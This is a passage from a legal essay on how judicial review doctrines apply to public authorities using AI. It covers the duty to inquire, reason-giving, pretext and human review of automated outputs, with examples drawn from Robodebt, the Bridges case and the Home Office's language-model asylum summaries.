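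The second factor is too generous to summaries. The paper treats them as low-risk when experts use them, because officials can make sure that nothing important is missing, but an official who reads only the summary cannot do that. The paper also says that AI currently cannot consider evidence and give reasons. That is too sweeping, since models can write reasons that stand up to checking. The factors do not depend on this claim, because who made the value judgments matters even if the model reasons well.

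### Whether the ground catches only absurd outputs

Critics had good reason to think the old *Wednesbury* test too weak. AUSPUBLAW's *Minister v SZVFW* (2018) suggests that it might have been called the "lunatic standard", because only a lunatic could fail it. *Li* relaxed the test in Australia, but claims of unreasonableness still rarely succeeded at first. Courts considered *Li* in more than 35 cases in the fourteen months after the judgment, and Barker and Nagel count only three in which such a claim succeeded. In one unsuccessful case, the judge called the decision "borderline" but upheld it because reasonable people could differ.

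The objection is largely correct about how courts review results. If the council's model recommends £100 for Dana and most officers would have paid her £300, a court will probably not intervene. English judges apply a sliding scale, looking more closely when fundamental rights are at stake, but Australian courts have not adopted it. An auditor who wants to catch mediocre outputs needs a stricter standard than the law's.

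The objection is much weaker against reviewing the reasoning behind a decision. The fee cut in the *Law Society* case was an ordinary policy choice, and many Robodebt demands were for believable amounts. A check for absurd outputs would have passed both. The errors became visible only when somebody asked what evidence supported each step.

Software also tends to repeat its errors, which makes them easier to prove. Showing that an official reasoned badly about one claimant does little to prove an error in the next case, but proof that averaged income cannot establish a debt undermined every debt that rested on averaging alone.

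However, easier proof did not end Robodebt quickly. By May 2017, a tribunal had ruled against the use of averaging about 29 times. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish. When another woman, Madeleine Masterton, went to court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. An authority can hide a repeated flaw by conceding to each person who finds it. The commission recommended that the government publish its algorithms for independent experts to examine, and consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

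A language model would be harder to audit this way than Robodebt, whose flaw was a single written rule. A model might misread the savings in three files out of every hundred, and in a different three if the council ran them all again. A claimant can prove only the mistake in their own file, but an auditor who runs thousands of files can measure the error rate. A court could then ask whether it was rational for the council to rely on the model without checking its figures.

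## What an official who relies on AI must find out and decide

Under the duty to inquire, English law already requires officials to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a lawful decision before they make it. If Dana's council relies on a language model, the duty may cover the model as well as her file. The official must then make the decision, and cannot leave it to the software.

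### The schools dispute in Tameside

In 1976 voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that wanted to keep the area's grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The previous council had agreed to replace them with comprehensive schools, which admit pupils of all abilities. The new council had only a few months to select pupils for the coming school year, and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary had a statutory power to step in when a council acted unreasonably. He used it to order the council to carry out its predecessor's plan.

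The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that Lord Diplock asked two questions about it:

1. Did the minister ask himself the right question? He had to decide whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. Whether its selection procedure would be satisfactory was a different matter.
2. Did he take reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it? He knew of the teachers' threat, but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

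Both questions matter when an authority buys software. Suppose a vendor tells Dana's council that its model agrees with experienced officers 95% of the time. Under the Act, the question is whether a resident can meet essential living costs, and the rate of agreement with officers does not measure that. Even if the council asks the right question, it still has to find out how the model performs on files like its own residents'.

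Later judges kept the duty to inquire narrow. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), distant relatives of Richard III argued that the Justice Secretary should have consulted more widely about where to rebury him. The High Court rejected the claim, holding that the choice of inquiries is mainly up to the authority. A claimant cannot win just by showing that more inquiries would have been sensible. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough.

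In *Balajigari* (2019), a case about migrants whom the Home Office had refused permission to settle, the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. The court also said that the duty to obtain this information comes from the need for a rational decision rather than from the applicant's right to a fair hearing. The duty therefore applies whether or not the applicant raises the point, which helps people who don't know that an official used AI.

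### How much an authority must know about its software

In the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, Paul Craig argues that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is enough, and suggests that judges apply closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate. The information required for a rational decision depends on the circumstances, so an authority that relies heavily on a system's recommendations may need to know whether the system is suitable and reliable.

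The two views often lead to the same result. A council that bought its model based on a brochure would fail under either. But suppose the council tested the model on 200 old files, found that it usually agreed with officers, and never checked how it handled evictions. On Huq's view, a judge might accept that a reasonable council could have stopped there, whereas Craig's approach would let the judge ask whether the test was good enough. Huq's position will probably appeal more to judges because it needs no new rule, but it gives careless authorities a lot of leeway.

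In asylum cases the gap is smaller, because English courts already look closely when fundamental rights are at stake. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the digital rights group commissioned from three barristers, describes a "heightened *Tameside* duty" for the Home Office's asylum tools. The barristers think that the department has to do five things:

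- measure how often the tools produce inaccurate output;
- assess whether they make asylum decisions worse;
- assess the risk of bias;
- consider whether something other than AI would save as much time;
- keep monitoring all of this after the rollout.

An auditor could use this list with few changes. It would be excessive for a spell-checker, but in Huq's view, officials need to inquire less into systems they rely on less.

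### The police force that never checked for bias

The best-known English ruling on an authority's ignorance of its own software is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police used cameras to scan faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities.

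The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable but did not accept it as an excuse, because the duty belonged to the force. The argument that an officer looked at each match before anyone acted on it did not persuade them either, because people misidentify faces too.

The court treated the equality duty as one of "process and not outcome", so the failure to check for bias was enough to breach it, even though the court did not find that the software was biased. A claimant can prove such a failure much more easily than bias inside a system they cannot examine. An auditor can likewise report that an authority has no record of testing for bias, without showing what a test would have found.

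The practical lesson of *Bridges* for buyers is that an authority should get the right to test a system before it signs the contract. The case does not settle how much an authority must know about a system's accuracy in general, because the equality duty is statutory, while the *Tameside* duty comes from common law.

### When a summary leaves out a fact

Long before language models began writing summaries for senior officials, judges had to decide what happens when a summary is incomplete. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister had to decide whether to grant land in the Northern Territory to Aboriginal claimants, and the law required him to consider any harm to others. A commissioner's report had underestimated how much of a mining company's uranium deposit lay on the land. The company wrote to the government to correct this, but officials left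 the correction out of their summary, and the minister approved the grant.

The High Court of Australia held that the minister had acted unlawfully. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read every paper and may rely on a summary, which can omit trivial facts. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister has to consider, and he reads nothing else, he has failed to consider it. It made no difference that the minister in this case did not know anything was missing.

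The Court of Appeal in England followed this reasoning in *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005). The government had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy, over fears that it damaged the liver. Officials knew facts about an expert's evidence that they had left out of the minister's briefing. The government argued that the law should treat a minister as knowing whatever the department knew. The judges disagreed, because nobody can weigh a fact they don't know. They still upheld the ban, because the law did not require the minister to know the missing information.

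Neither government could rely on what its officials knew, so an authority can hardly rely on what a language model has processed. Under the *Carltona* principle, from a 1943 case, English law often treats an official's decision as the minister's own. Sales warns against assuming that this extends to an automated system. The barristers advising Open Rights Group agree that it is not enough for a tool to take a consideration into account if the person deciding has not.

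Suppose a model summarises Dana's file and mentions her son but leaves out his asthma. An official who reads only the summary has failed to consider the needs of a child under section 2(b). In law the failure is the council's, because the model owes no duty. If the official also reads the file, the omission does not make the decision unlawful. The council may also have made an earlier, separate error by adopting the model without finding out how often it omits such facts.

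A summary can also change what a person said. Johari (2026) points out that a retrieval tool finds existing text, whereas a generative model writes new text and so reconstructs the testimony. If an asylum seeker said that men in uniform took her brother, the model might write that the police arrested him. If that is wrong and an official relies on it, the claimant may be able to argue that the decision rests on a material mistake of fact. An index of the paragraphs where she mentions her brother would carry less risk.

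### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office uses two tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches the department's policy notes to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in the countries claimants have fled. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. All caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summarising tool since April 2026.

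The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the official figures. The figures for live use come from Open Rights Group's investigation, which relied on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests, and from Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which gives further details from the full report.

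| | Pilots, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All, before caseworkers used them | 203, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases |
| Summaries that failed | 9% | 22% at a first review, 15% after a second |
| Accuracy of the policy search tool | 79% of surveyed users confident, 5% not confident | No continuing quality check |

In the pilots, summaries cut the average time caseworkers took to review a transcript by 23 minutes (32%), and the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions. But specialists had removed the faulty summaries before any caseworker saw them, so the pilot could not show how faulty summaries affect decisions in live use, where most summaries are not screened.

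Some of the other figures are less reliable than they look. In the pilot survey, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people replied, so that is about six caseworkers. The 0.3% depends on an estimate of the number of cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Even so small a share can be enough to estimate the failure rate. If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the first-review figure is accurate to within about six percentage points, however many summaries there were. The more serious problem is that faulty summaries among the rest went to caseworkers unchecked.

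The rise from 9% to 22% also compares figures based on different tests. Specialists in the pilot rejected summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a live summary fails only if it is not useful for understanding the case or scores 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on that criterion cannot fail it. Some serious omissions may still make a summary fail as not useful. Legally, a low score for omissions should be enough to fail a summary, because the omission of a material fact made the Australian minister's decision unlawful.

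The department's main response is that caseworkers do not depend on the summaries. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, an omission from a summary does not matter.

Illingworth doubts that they do, because the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts. He thinks the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. His suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The pilot figures imply that a review fell from about 72 minutes to 49, and people read faster when they already know the outline. Some caseworkers also used the summary to remind themselves of a case they had seen before. A log of which pages caseworkers opened would be better evidence than the average time.

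The Home Office has a respectable defence under the narrow test in *Plantagenet Alliance*. It ran pilots, measured errors and surveyed users, which is far more than South Wales Police had done about bias. Its defence is weaker for what it did next. In its own evaluation, the department recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, and admitted that the summarising pilot was too small to test for different outcomes across all groups. In April Norris said that specialists were still testing the search tool, but by August his successor had confirmed that they had stopped. The department also now knows that more than a fifth of the summaries it sampled failed a first review, and it would struggle to justify carrying on without finding out why.

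Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit, which the department does not plan to do. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the borders inspector had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

### Delegation and fettering

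An official who makes every proper inquiry still acts unlawfully if they let someone without legal authority make the decision. This is called unlawful delegation. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council required a cinema to show only films that the British Board of Film Censors had approved. The court held the requirement unlawful because it gave the council's power to a private body. A council that bound itself to accept a vendor's recommendations would make much the same mistake.

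An official who refuses to consider any exception to a policy fetters their discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry gave grants for new equipment but refused them for any item under £25. A company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Dana's council can therefore have a policy of normally following its model, provided an officer will listen when she explains why her case is different.

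An official who takes advice has not delegated the decision, and Sales applies the same rule to software. He notes that courts increasingly accept the value of consistent policies, which systems can help to apply. The problem arises when an official defers to the system without thinking. He suggests that some powers may be unsuitable for a system with no human oversight, and that AI might instead flag cases for a person to examine. The barristers advising Open Rights Group did not pursue arguments about delegation or fettering of discretion against the Home Office, because caseworkers appeared to be using the tools as an aid. They added that this could change depending on how caseworkers use the tools in practice.

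If an Act requires an official to exercise judgment, the official cannot justify rubber-stamping by its results or its cost. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) cites the American law professor Adam Samaha, who has argued that rubber-stamping can sometimes produce decisions of acceptable quality at a tolerable cost. That may be a good argument for changing the law so that a system can decide routine cases.

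### What makes human review real

According to Sales, the use of an automated system could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show that their oversight was more than token, that they had the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that they considered all the relevant data. Signing a recommendation is not enough to show any of these.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for information and thinking about it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes two kinds of mistake that it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows advice that is wrong. An incomplete summary can lead an official to make an omission error, and a bad recommendation can lead to a commission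 error.

The evidence that officials suffer from automation bias is mixed. A 2012 review of 74 papers found the effect in many fields, including aviation and healthcare. But when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in all, they found no sign of it. Participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts after seeing a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance. They were no more likely to follow the number if they believed that an algorithm, rather than a person, had produced it. Civil servants, tested soon after a scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, were less likely to follow it.

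In one of the same experiments, participants relied more on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name than when the teacher had a Dutch one. Albright found a similar pattern in American bail decisions, where judges were more likely to override an algorithm in favour of harsher conditions when the defendant was Black. A human reviewer who often disagrees with the software may therefore be adding prejudice instead of correcting errors.

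Whether people defer to a system seems to depend on the conditions they work in. Kazim and Tomlinson report that automation bias is more likely when people have too much to do or the output is hard to check, and that an overloaded person may lean on a system without trusting it. People may check more carefully when an error would have serious consequences, which should help in asylum cases. But the pilot summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search dozens of pages for its source.

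The borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), describes other warning signs. In a July 2025 survey, about 84% of the decision-makers who replied thought senior managers put quantity before quality. Over roughly a year, 42% of decision-makers left, typically after about 11 months in the job. None of the main units met the target of 75% of decisions reaching a satisfactory standard, and by the inspectors' count only 54% of decisions did. The summarising tool did not cause these problems, since most of this evidence predates it, but they make a caseworker under pressure less likely to read 50 pages to check a one-page summary.

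An auditor can test whether officials actually review the system's output. The auditor can start by counting how often officials depart from it, but a low figure may only mean that the system is usually right. Putting known errors into a sample of training cases and counting how many the officials catch would reveal more. The barristers advising Open Rights Group also want software that makes caseworkers open the original evidence, and a record of each step caseworkers take. Norris said in another answer that the Home Office already logs every question put to the search tool, which provides part of such a record.

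### The gap in Article 22C

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, has given people rights when a computer makes a significant decision about them using their personal data. They can get information about the decision, put their side, contest the result and have a person intervene. Huq explains that these rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a person is meaningfully involved, Article 22C does not apply, even when AI materially influenced the outcome.

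An applicant therefore has none of these rights if the official properly examined the file before agreeing with the model's recommendation. If the official approved the recommendation without properly examining the file, there is a good argument that Article 22C applies, since nobody was meaningfully involved. But to make that argument, the applicant would need to know how the official worked, and may not know that the authority used AI.

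The Home Office does not tell asylum claimants when it uses its AI tools or show them the summaries. The barristers advising Open Rights Group think this is probably unlawful on other grounds. They argue that common law fairness entitles claimants to know about the AI and see the summary, and that ordinary data protection rights let people see and correct their personal data, subject to an exemption for immigration control. Their practical argument for showing claimants the summary is strong, because the claimant is most likely to notice that it has left out an arrest or a beating. The Home Office says it does not tell claimants because the summary does not replace a full review of the transcript, but claimants have no way to check this.

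## Reasons, later reasons and pretext

People who never see an AI system's recommendation have to rely on the reasons the authority gives them. The law does not always require reasons, but when an authority gives them, courts reviewing the decision usually assume they are the real ones.

### When an authority must explain itself

In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), four men serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had decided the minimum time each would spend in prison. They could work out the periods, which ranged from 11 to 20 years, from the dates of their first parole reviews, but nobody had told them why he chose those periods.

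Lord Mustill, speaking for the House of Lords, accepted that English law has no general duty to give reasons. But fairness can require them, and he had no doubt that it did here. The length of the term was the most important thing in a prisoner's life, yet the prisoner was given no explanation for it: "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." He added that without reasons, a prisoner had almost no means of finding out whether the minister had made an error that a court could correct.

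The government replied that each man knew the facts of his crime and could deduce the rest. Mustill disagreed, because a prisoner did not know how the judge and the minister had viewed those facts, or what else they had seen. Dana is in a similar position in the invented hardship case, because she knows what she wrote in her application but not how the model used it or what the council put in the prompt.

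The Lords also held that prisoners were entitled to the gist of the advice that judges gave the Home Secretary, so that they could answer it before he decided. An AI recommendation is also a kind of advice, and Dana could argue that she should see its gist in time to respond. Accepting that argument would extend *Doody* a long way, from a decision about years in prison to one about a few hundred pounds, and a court might not go that far.

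Judges are more willing to require reasons when a body acts like a court. Oxford University Press' *Reasons* describes the case of Cunningham, a prison officer whose compensation was less than half of what an employment tribunal would have awarded. The board that set the figure gave no reasons and he had no right of appeal, so the Court of Appeal held that the board had to explain its decision. By contrast, the High Court held in 1993 that a funding council did not have to explain the research rating it had given a dental institute. The judges in that case were deferring to the academic judgment of experts, so an authority that uses software to produce risk scores has a much weaker case for relying on the ruling.

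### What makes reasons adequate

The leading English guidance comes from *South Bucks v Porter (No 2)* (2004), about a woman who lived in a mobile home on her own land without planning permission. Building's *South Bucks DC v Porter (No 2)* reports that the Court of Appeal thought a planning inspector had given insufficient reasons for letting her stay, but the House of Lords disagreed. Reasons can be short, but they must let a reader understand why the official reached the decision and how they resolved the main points in dispute. Australian legislation is more specific. Where an Act requires written reasons, they must state the findings on important facts and refer to the evidence for them.

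If the council tells Dana only that she does not meet the criteria, its reasons are inadequate. They are probably adequate if it explains that she has not shown a sudden loss of income because her former employer has not confirmed that she lost her job. Those reasons may still be wrong, since the Act does not require a letter from an employer, but Dana now knows enough to object on that ground.

Organisations that make decisions in bulk often fall short of this standard. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users specific reasons when they remove a post or restrict an account. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the material came under the rule. This is only a rough indication, because the sample is small and a language model did the first round of coding.

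A council could easily use a language model to write better reasons than these, but those reasons might not be true. Brandes also tested how much a computer can check automatically, using three invented decision records and 164 versions of them, each with one defect. The standard format check caught every version that lacked a required field and none of the others. A record that was complete and consistent but false passed even when further checks were added. An auditor can therefore automate the search for missing reasons and have a person judge whether the reasons given are specific enough, but needs evidence from outside the record to find out whether they are true.

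### Reasons supplied afterwards

American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made it. In *SEC v Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on earlier court rulings, but the Supreme Court found that they did not support the decision. The court also refused to uphold the decision on other grounds that the commission's lawyers offered. The commission then reached the same result for reasons of its own, and in 1947 the court upheld it.

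The Supreme Court restated the rule in 2020. According to Brandes, an agency whose explanation is too thin may elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. The court thought this makes agencies accountable and spares claimants from chasing "a moving target".

English courts take a similar view. Sales cites *Bancoult* (2007), a Court of Appeal ruling on the exclusion of the Chagos Islanders from their homeland, for the rule that officials who had to give reasons when they made a decision cannot ordinarily change or expand them later. The House of Lords reversed the result in 2008, but Sales still treats the case as authority on this point. The rule applies even to honest officials, because an official facing a lawsuit may sincerely remember the decision in a way that happens to answer the claim.

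Judges are more flexible when the authority gave no reasons at first. New Law Journal describes a college that rejected a student's complaint about her grades and gave its reasons only in a later letter. The judge accepted the explanation, though "not without considerable hesitation".

Sales suggests that courts should in principle be more willing to accept later reasons from automated systems, which may have difficulty producing them at the time of the decision. He would still have judges examine such reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the output. His suggestion suits a scoring system whose developers need a week to analyse a result, but it suits a language model much less well, because the model can write reasons in seconds along with its recommendation.

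Later reasons from a language model also deserve more suspicion than those from an official, who may remember something of the decision. A model ordinarily has nothing from an earlier run except the saved text. If the council asks in March why the model recommended refusing Dana in January, the model generates an explanation that fits the January text. The council should therefore save the prompt, the model version and the full output when it makes the decision.

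### How the system works and why Dana was refused

Jennifer Cobbe, whose work on reviewable decision-making appeared earlier, separates an explanation of how an authority made a decision from the reasons why. With AI it helps to divide the explanation again. The council could write any of these to Dana:

- A description of the system: "We use a language model that agreed with experienced officers in 95% of test cases."
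- A cause: "The model recommended refusal because your file contained no letter from your employer."
- A justification: "We refused your claim because the evidence does not show a sudden loss of income, which the Act requires."

The description is the same for every applicant and gives Dana nothing to dispute. The duty to give reasons requires a justification that connects the facts of her case to the Act. A council can write one without knowing what caused the model's output, so the justification may not match the cause. For example, the missing letter may be a proper ground for refusal even if her spelling caused the output.

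*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should require justification instead of explanation, partly because explanations of the algorithm ignore the social setting of the decision. Most applicants do need a justification more than an explanation. But justifications are easy to invent, and nobody can tell whether one is real without some evidence of what caused the decision.

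### Explanation rights in the EU

EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their decisions. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Scholars long disagreed over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because the law mentions such an explanation only in its preamble.

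The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm behind the assessment had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used, and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, neither would a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step.

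If the firm refused by citing trade secrets, it would still have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the firm's interests against the customer's.

The word "actually" matters most for AI, because it rules out merely plausible explanations. An authority that uses a language model may not know which principles the model applied. The court suggested a partial solution, telling people how far different data would have changed the result. An authority can find this out by running the system again with different data, without understanding its internal workings.

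The ruling is more about what caused a decision than whether the decision was justified. If a lender truthfully tells a customer that her postcode lowered her score, it has largely explained the result, but not whether it may use her postcode. As with Britain's Article 22C, an authority may avoid this right to an explanation by meaningfully involving a person in the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies more widely, covering decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final choice. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The high-risk systems covered include many used in employment, migration and access to essential services.

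It is not entirely clear whether people can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 but did not mention Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendments leave alone keep their original dates. Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since August.

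But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. An authority could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. The amended Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, which may further delay the right to an explanation. An applicant who needs an explanation now would do better to rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated, or on the national duty to give reasons.

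### When the stated reason may be false

American courts presume that officials act properly, and they rarely ask what an official was really thinking. In *United States v Morgan* (1941), livestock traders challenged the rates that the Agriculture Secretary had set for them. A trial court let their lawyers question him about how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened, because courts do not question judges about how they reached their judgments and officials deserved the same respect.

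*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971) allowed exceptions to the rule against questioning officials about their reasons. The Transportation Secretary had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without making formal findings, and the government defended the decision with statements prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court found these statements inadequate and sent the case back for review on the full record. It said judges could question officials if there was no other way to learn the basis of a decision. If an agency did make findings at the time, a claimant would need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before officials could be questioned.

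Officials may also have motives that they don't mention. A politician may adopt a sound policy for the stated reasons and also hope that it pleases supporters. An American court will not set the policy aside for that hope alone, because a claimant who alleges pretext has to show more than an additional motive.

### The census question

The claimants proved pretext in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, had decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were US citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. The Supreme Court held that the evidence could support his choice of a census question over other ways of getting the data, but he lost even though his explanation was adequate.

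By five votes to four, however, the court found that the explanation did not match what had happened. Several pieces of evidence persuaded it:

- Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights.
- His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his own task to "find the best rationale".
- The director first tried to get requests for the data from Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and both attempts failed.
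- The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself.
- Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter, which asked specifically for a census question.
- The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Chief Justice Roberts found that the steps together showed that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived", though he did not think any one of them was improper. The law requires agencies to explain themselves so that courts and the public can examine genuine reasons, and accepting an invented one would defeat that purpose. The court did not rule that a citizenship question was unlawful in itself. SCOTUSblog reported at the time that the government could try again but had almost no time left before printing the forms. The census went ahead without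 the question.

Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, dissented on this point. He wrote that the court had never before rejected an agency's action only because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. He feared "an endless morass of discovery and policy disputes", since opponents of a policy can nearly always allege a hidden motive. The majority agreed that such cases should be rare.

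This case also depended on unusual access to internal documents. After the lawsuit began, Ross filed a further memo revealing that he had been considering the question for some time before the Justice Department's request. The government then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. Ross never testified, so the evidence came from what people wrote and did over a year.

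An auditor could look for similar evidence where officials use AI. If an official keeps rewording a prompt until the model supports a refusal, and then sends the applicant only the final answer, the official is doing much the same thing as the policy director did. The auditor could see this in the prompt log, if the authority kept one.

### The English duty of candour

English law relies less on suspicion of bad faith and more on the duty of candour, which requires the authority to be honest with the court about the reasoning behind a decision as well as the facts. An English minister who held emails like those in the census case would have to give the court a truthful account of them, even if the claimant had not first made a strong showing of bad faith. Sales notes that an authority that breaches the duty may have to pay costs.

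The court mostly takes the authority's account on trust. Judges generally refuse to order disclosure of documents to test that account unless something already suggests that it is inaccurate, and a claimant who has seen no documents will struggle to find anything that does.

AI adds another difficulty, because an authority cannot disclose what it does not know. Dana's council could disclose everything its staff know and still be unable to say why the model recommended refusal. Sales has two suggestions that would help. When the challenge is to an automated system, the duty of candour should apply before a claim begins, since claimants need to know how the system works before they can frame an argument. And if there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could require the authority to explain adequately how the system works and what results it produces, beyond the single case. He compares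 this to judges' power to draw conclusions against a party who could have called a witness and did not. An authority that expected to have to give such an explanation would have a good reason to test its system before anyone sued.

### The argument from human opacity

A defender of government AI could build an argument on the fact that officials' minds are hidden too:

1. Courts cannot observe an official's real reasoning and seldom try to.
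2. They still accept an official's stated reasons if these are adequate, date from the time of the decision, and show no strong sign of bad faith.
3. The workings of an AI system are no more hidden from a court than an official's mind.
4. No other difference between officials and AI systems justifies a stricter rule for AI.
5. Therefore courts may accept an AI system's stated reasons on the same terms.

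The first two premises describe American law accurately and English law approximately, but not all of the courts' reasons for these rules apply to software. *Morgan* rested on respect for another branch of government, and the Supreme Court has also called inquiries into official motives "a substantial intrusion". Running a vendor's model on a thousand test files does not intrude on a minister's private deliberations.

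Arvind Salem disputes the fourth premise in an article in The Regulatory Review. He compares the opacity of AI to pretext, since in both cases the stated reason may differ from the real one. But he would hold AI to a stricter rule than humans, because human error is unavoidable while using AI is a choice, and because oaths and whistleblower protections do not apply to a model.

An official who adopts a model's reasons is still bound by the oath, which gives some assurance that officials believe what they sign. But an official who cannot tell whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones can sign them in good faith and still be wrong. Similarly, whistleblowers can only report problems they know about.

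A better reply to Salem is that an auditor can rerun a model but not an official. The auditor could delete the earlier refusal from Dana's file and run the model again to see whether the recommendation changes. A model that the auditor can still run is easier to test than a mind, so the third premise is false at least for such models. This weakens Salem's case for avoiding AI altogether, because an agency can test a model for hidden influences that it could not isolate in its staff.

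But the same reply also weakens the argument it was meant to support. Courts accept untested reasons from people partly because no good test exists. An authority that could easily have tested its model and did not has little claim to the same trust. Testing has practical limits, because vendors retire old versions, answers vary between runs, and a changed result shows that a fact mattered but does not reveal all the reasons for the decision. These limits are grounds for keeping good records and running many tests.

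Courts may still accept AI-written reasons in practice. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, predict that if an American regulation has good evidence and a coherent explanation on its face, a court is unlikely to examine how the agency used AI, unless something else makes the judge suspicious. This is plausible for regulations, because staff review and public comment usually come between a model's draft and the final text. Jones and Ünel add that an agency has a stronger legal position if the model sets out several options with their drawbacks and officials choose between them. Dana has less protection, because a single officer may approve the model's recommendation within minutes.

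The argument therefore supports at most a starting presumption that the stated reasons are the real ones. That presumption should be stronger if a person reached the decision independently and weaker if the authority never tested the model. An auditor does not need to adopt even that presumption, because judges defer to officials partly out of respect for another branch of government, which is not a reason for an auditor to do so.

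### Asking the model to show its work

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping considers whether a model's chain of thought could help American agencies meet their duty to explain decisions. Ping thinks a government tool must do three things reasonably well: use the evidence accurately and with no more bias than a person would, explain its steps in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result, and give an explanation that matches the reasoning it actually followed.

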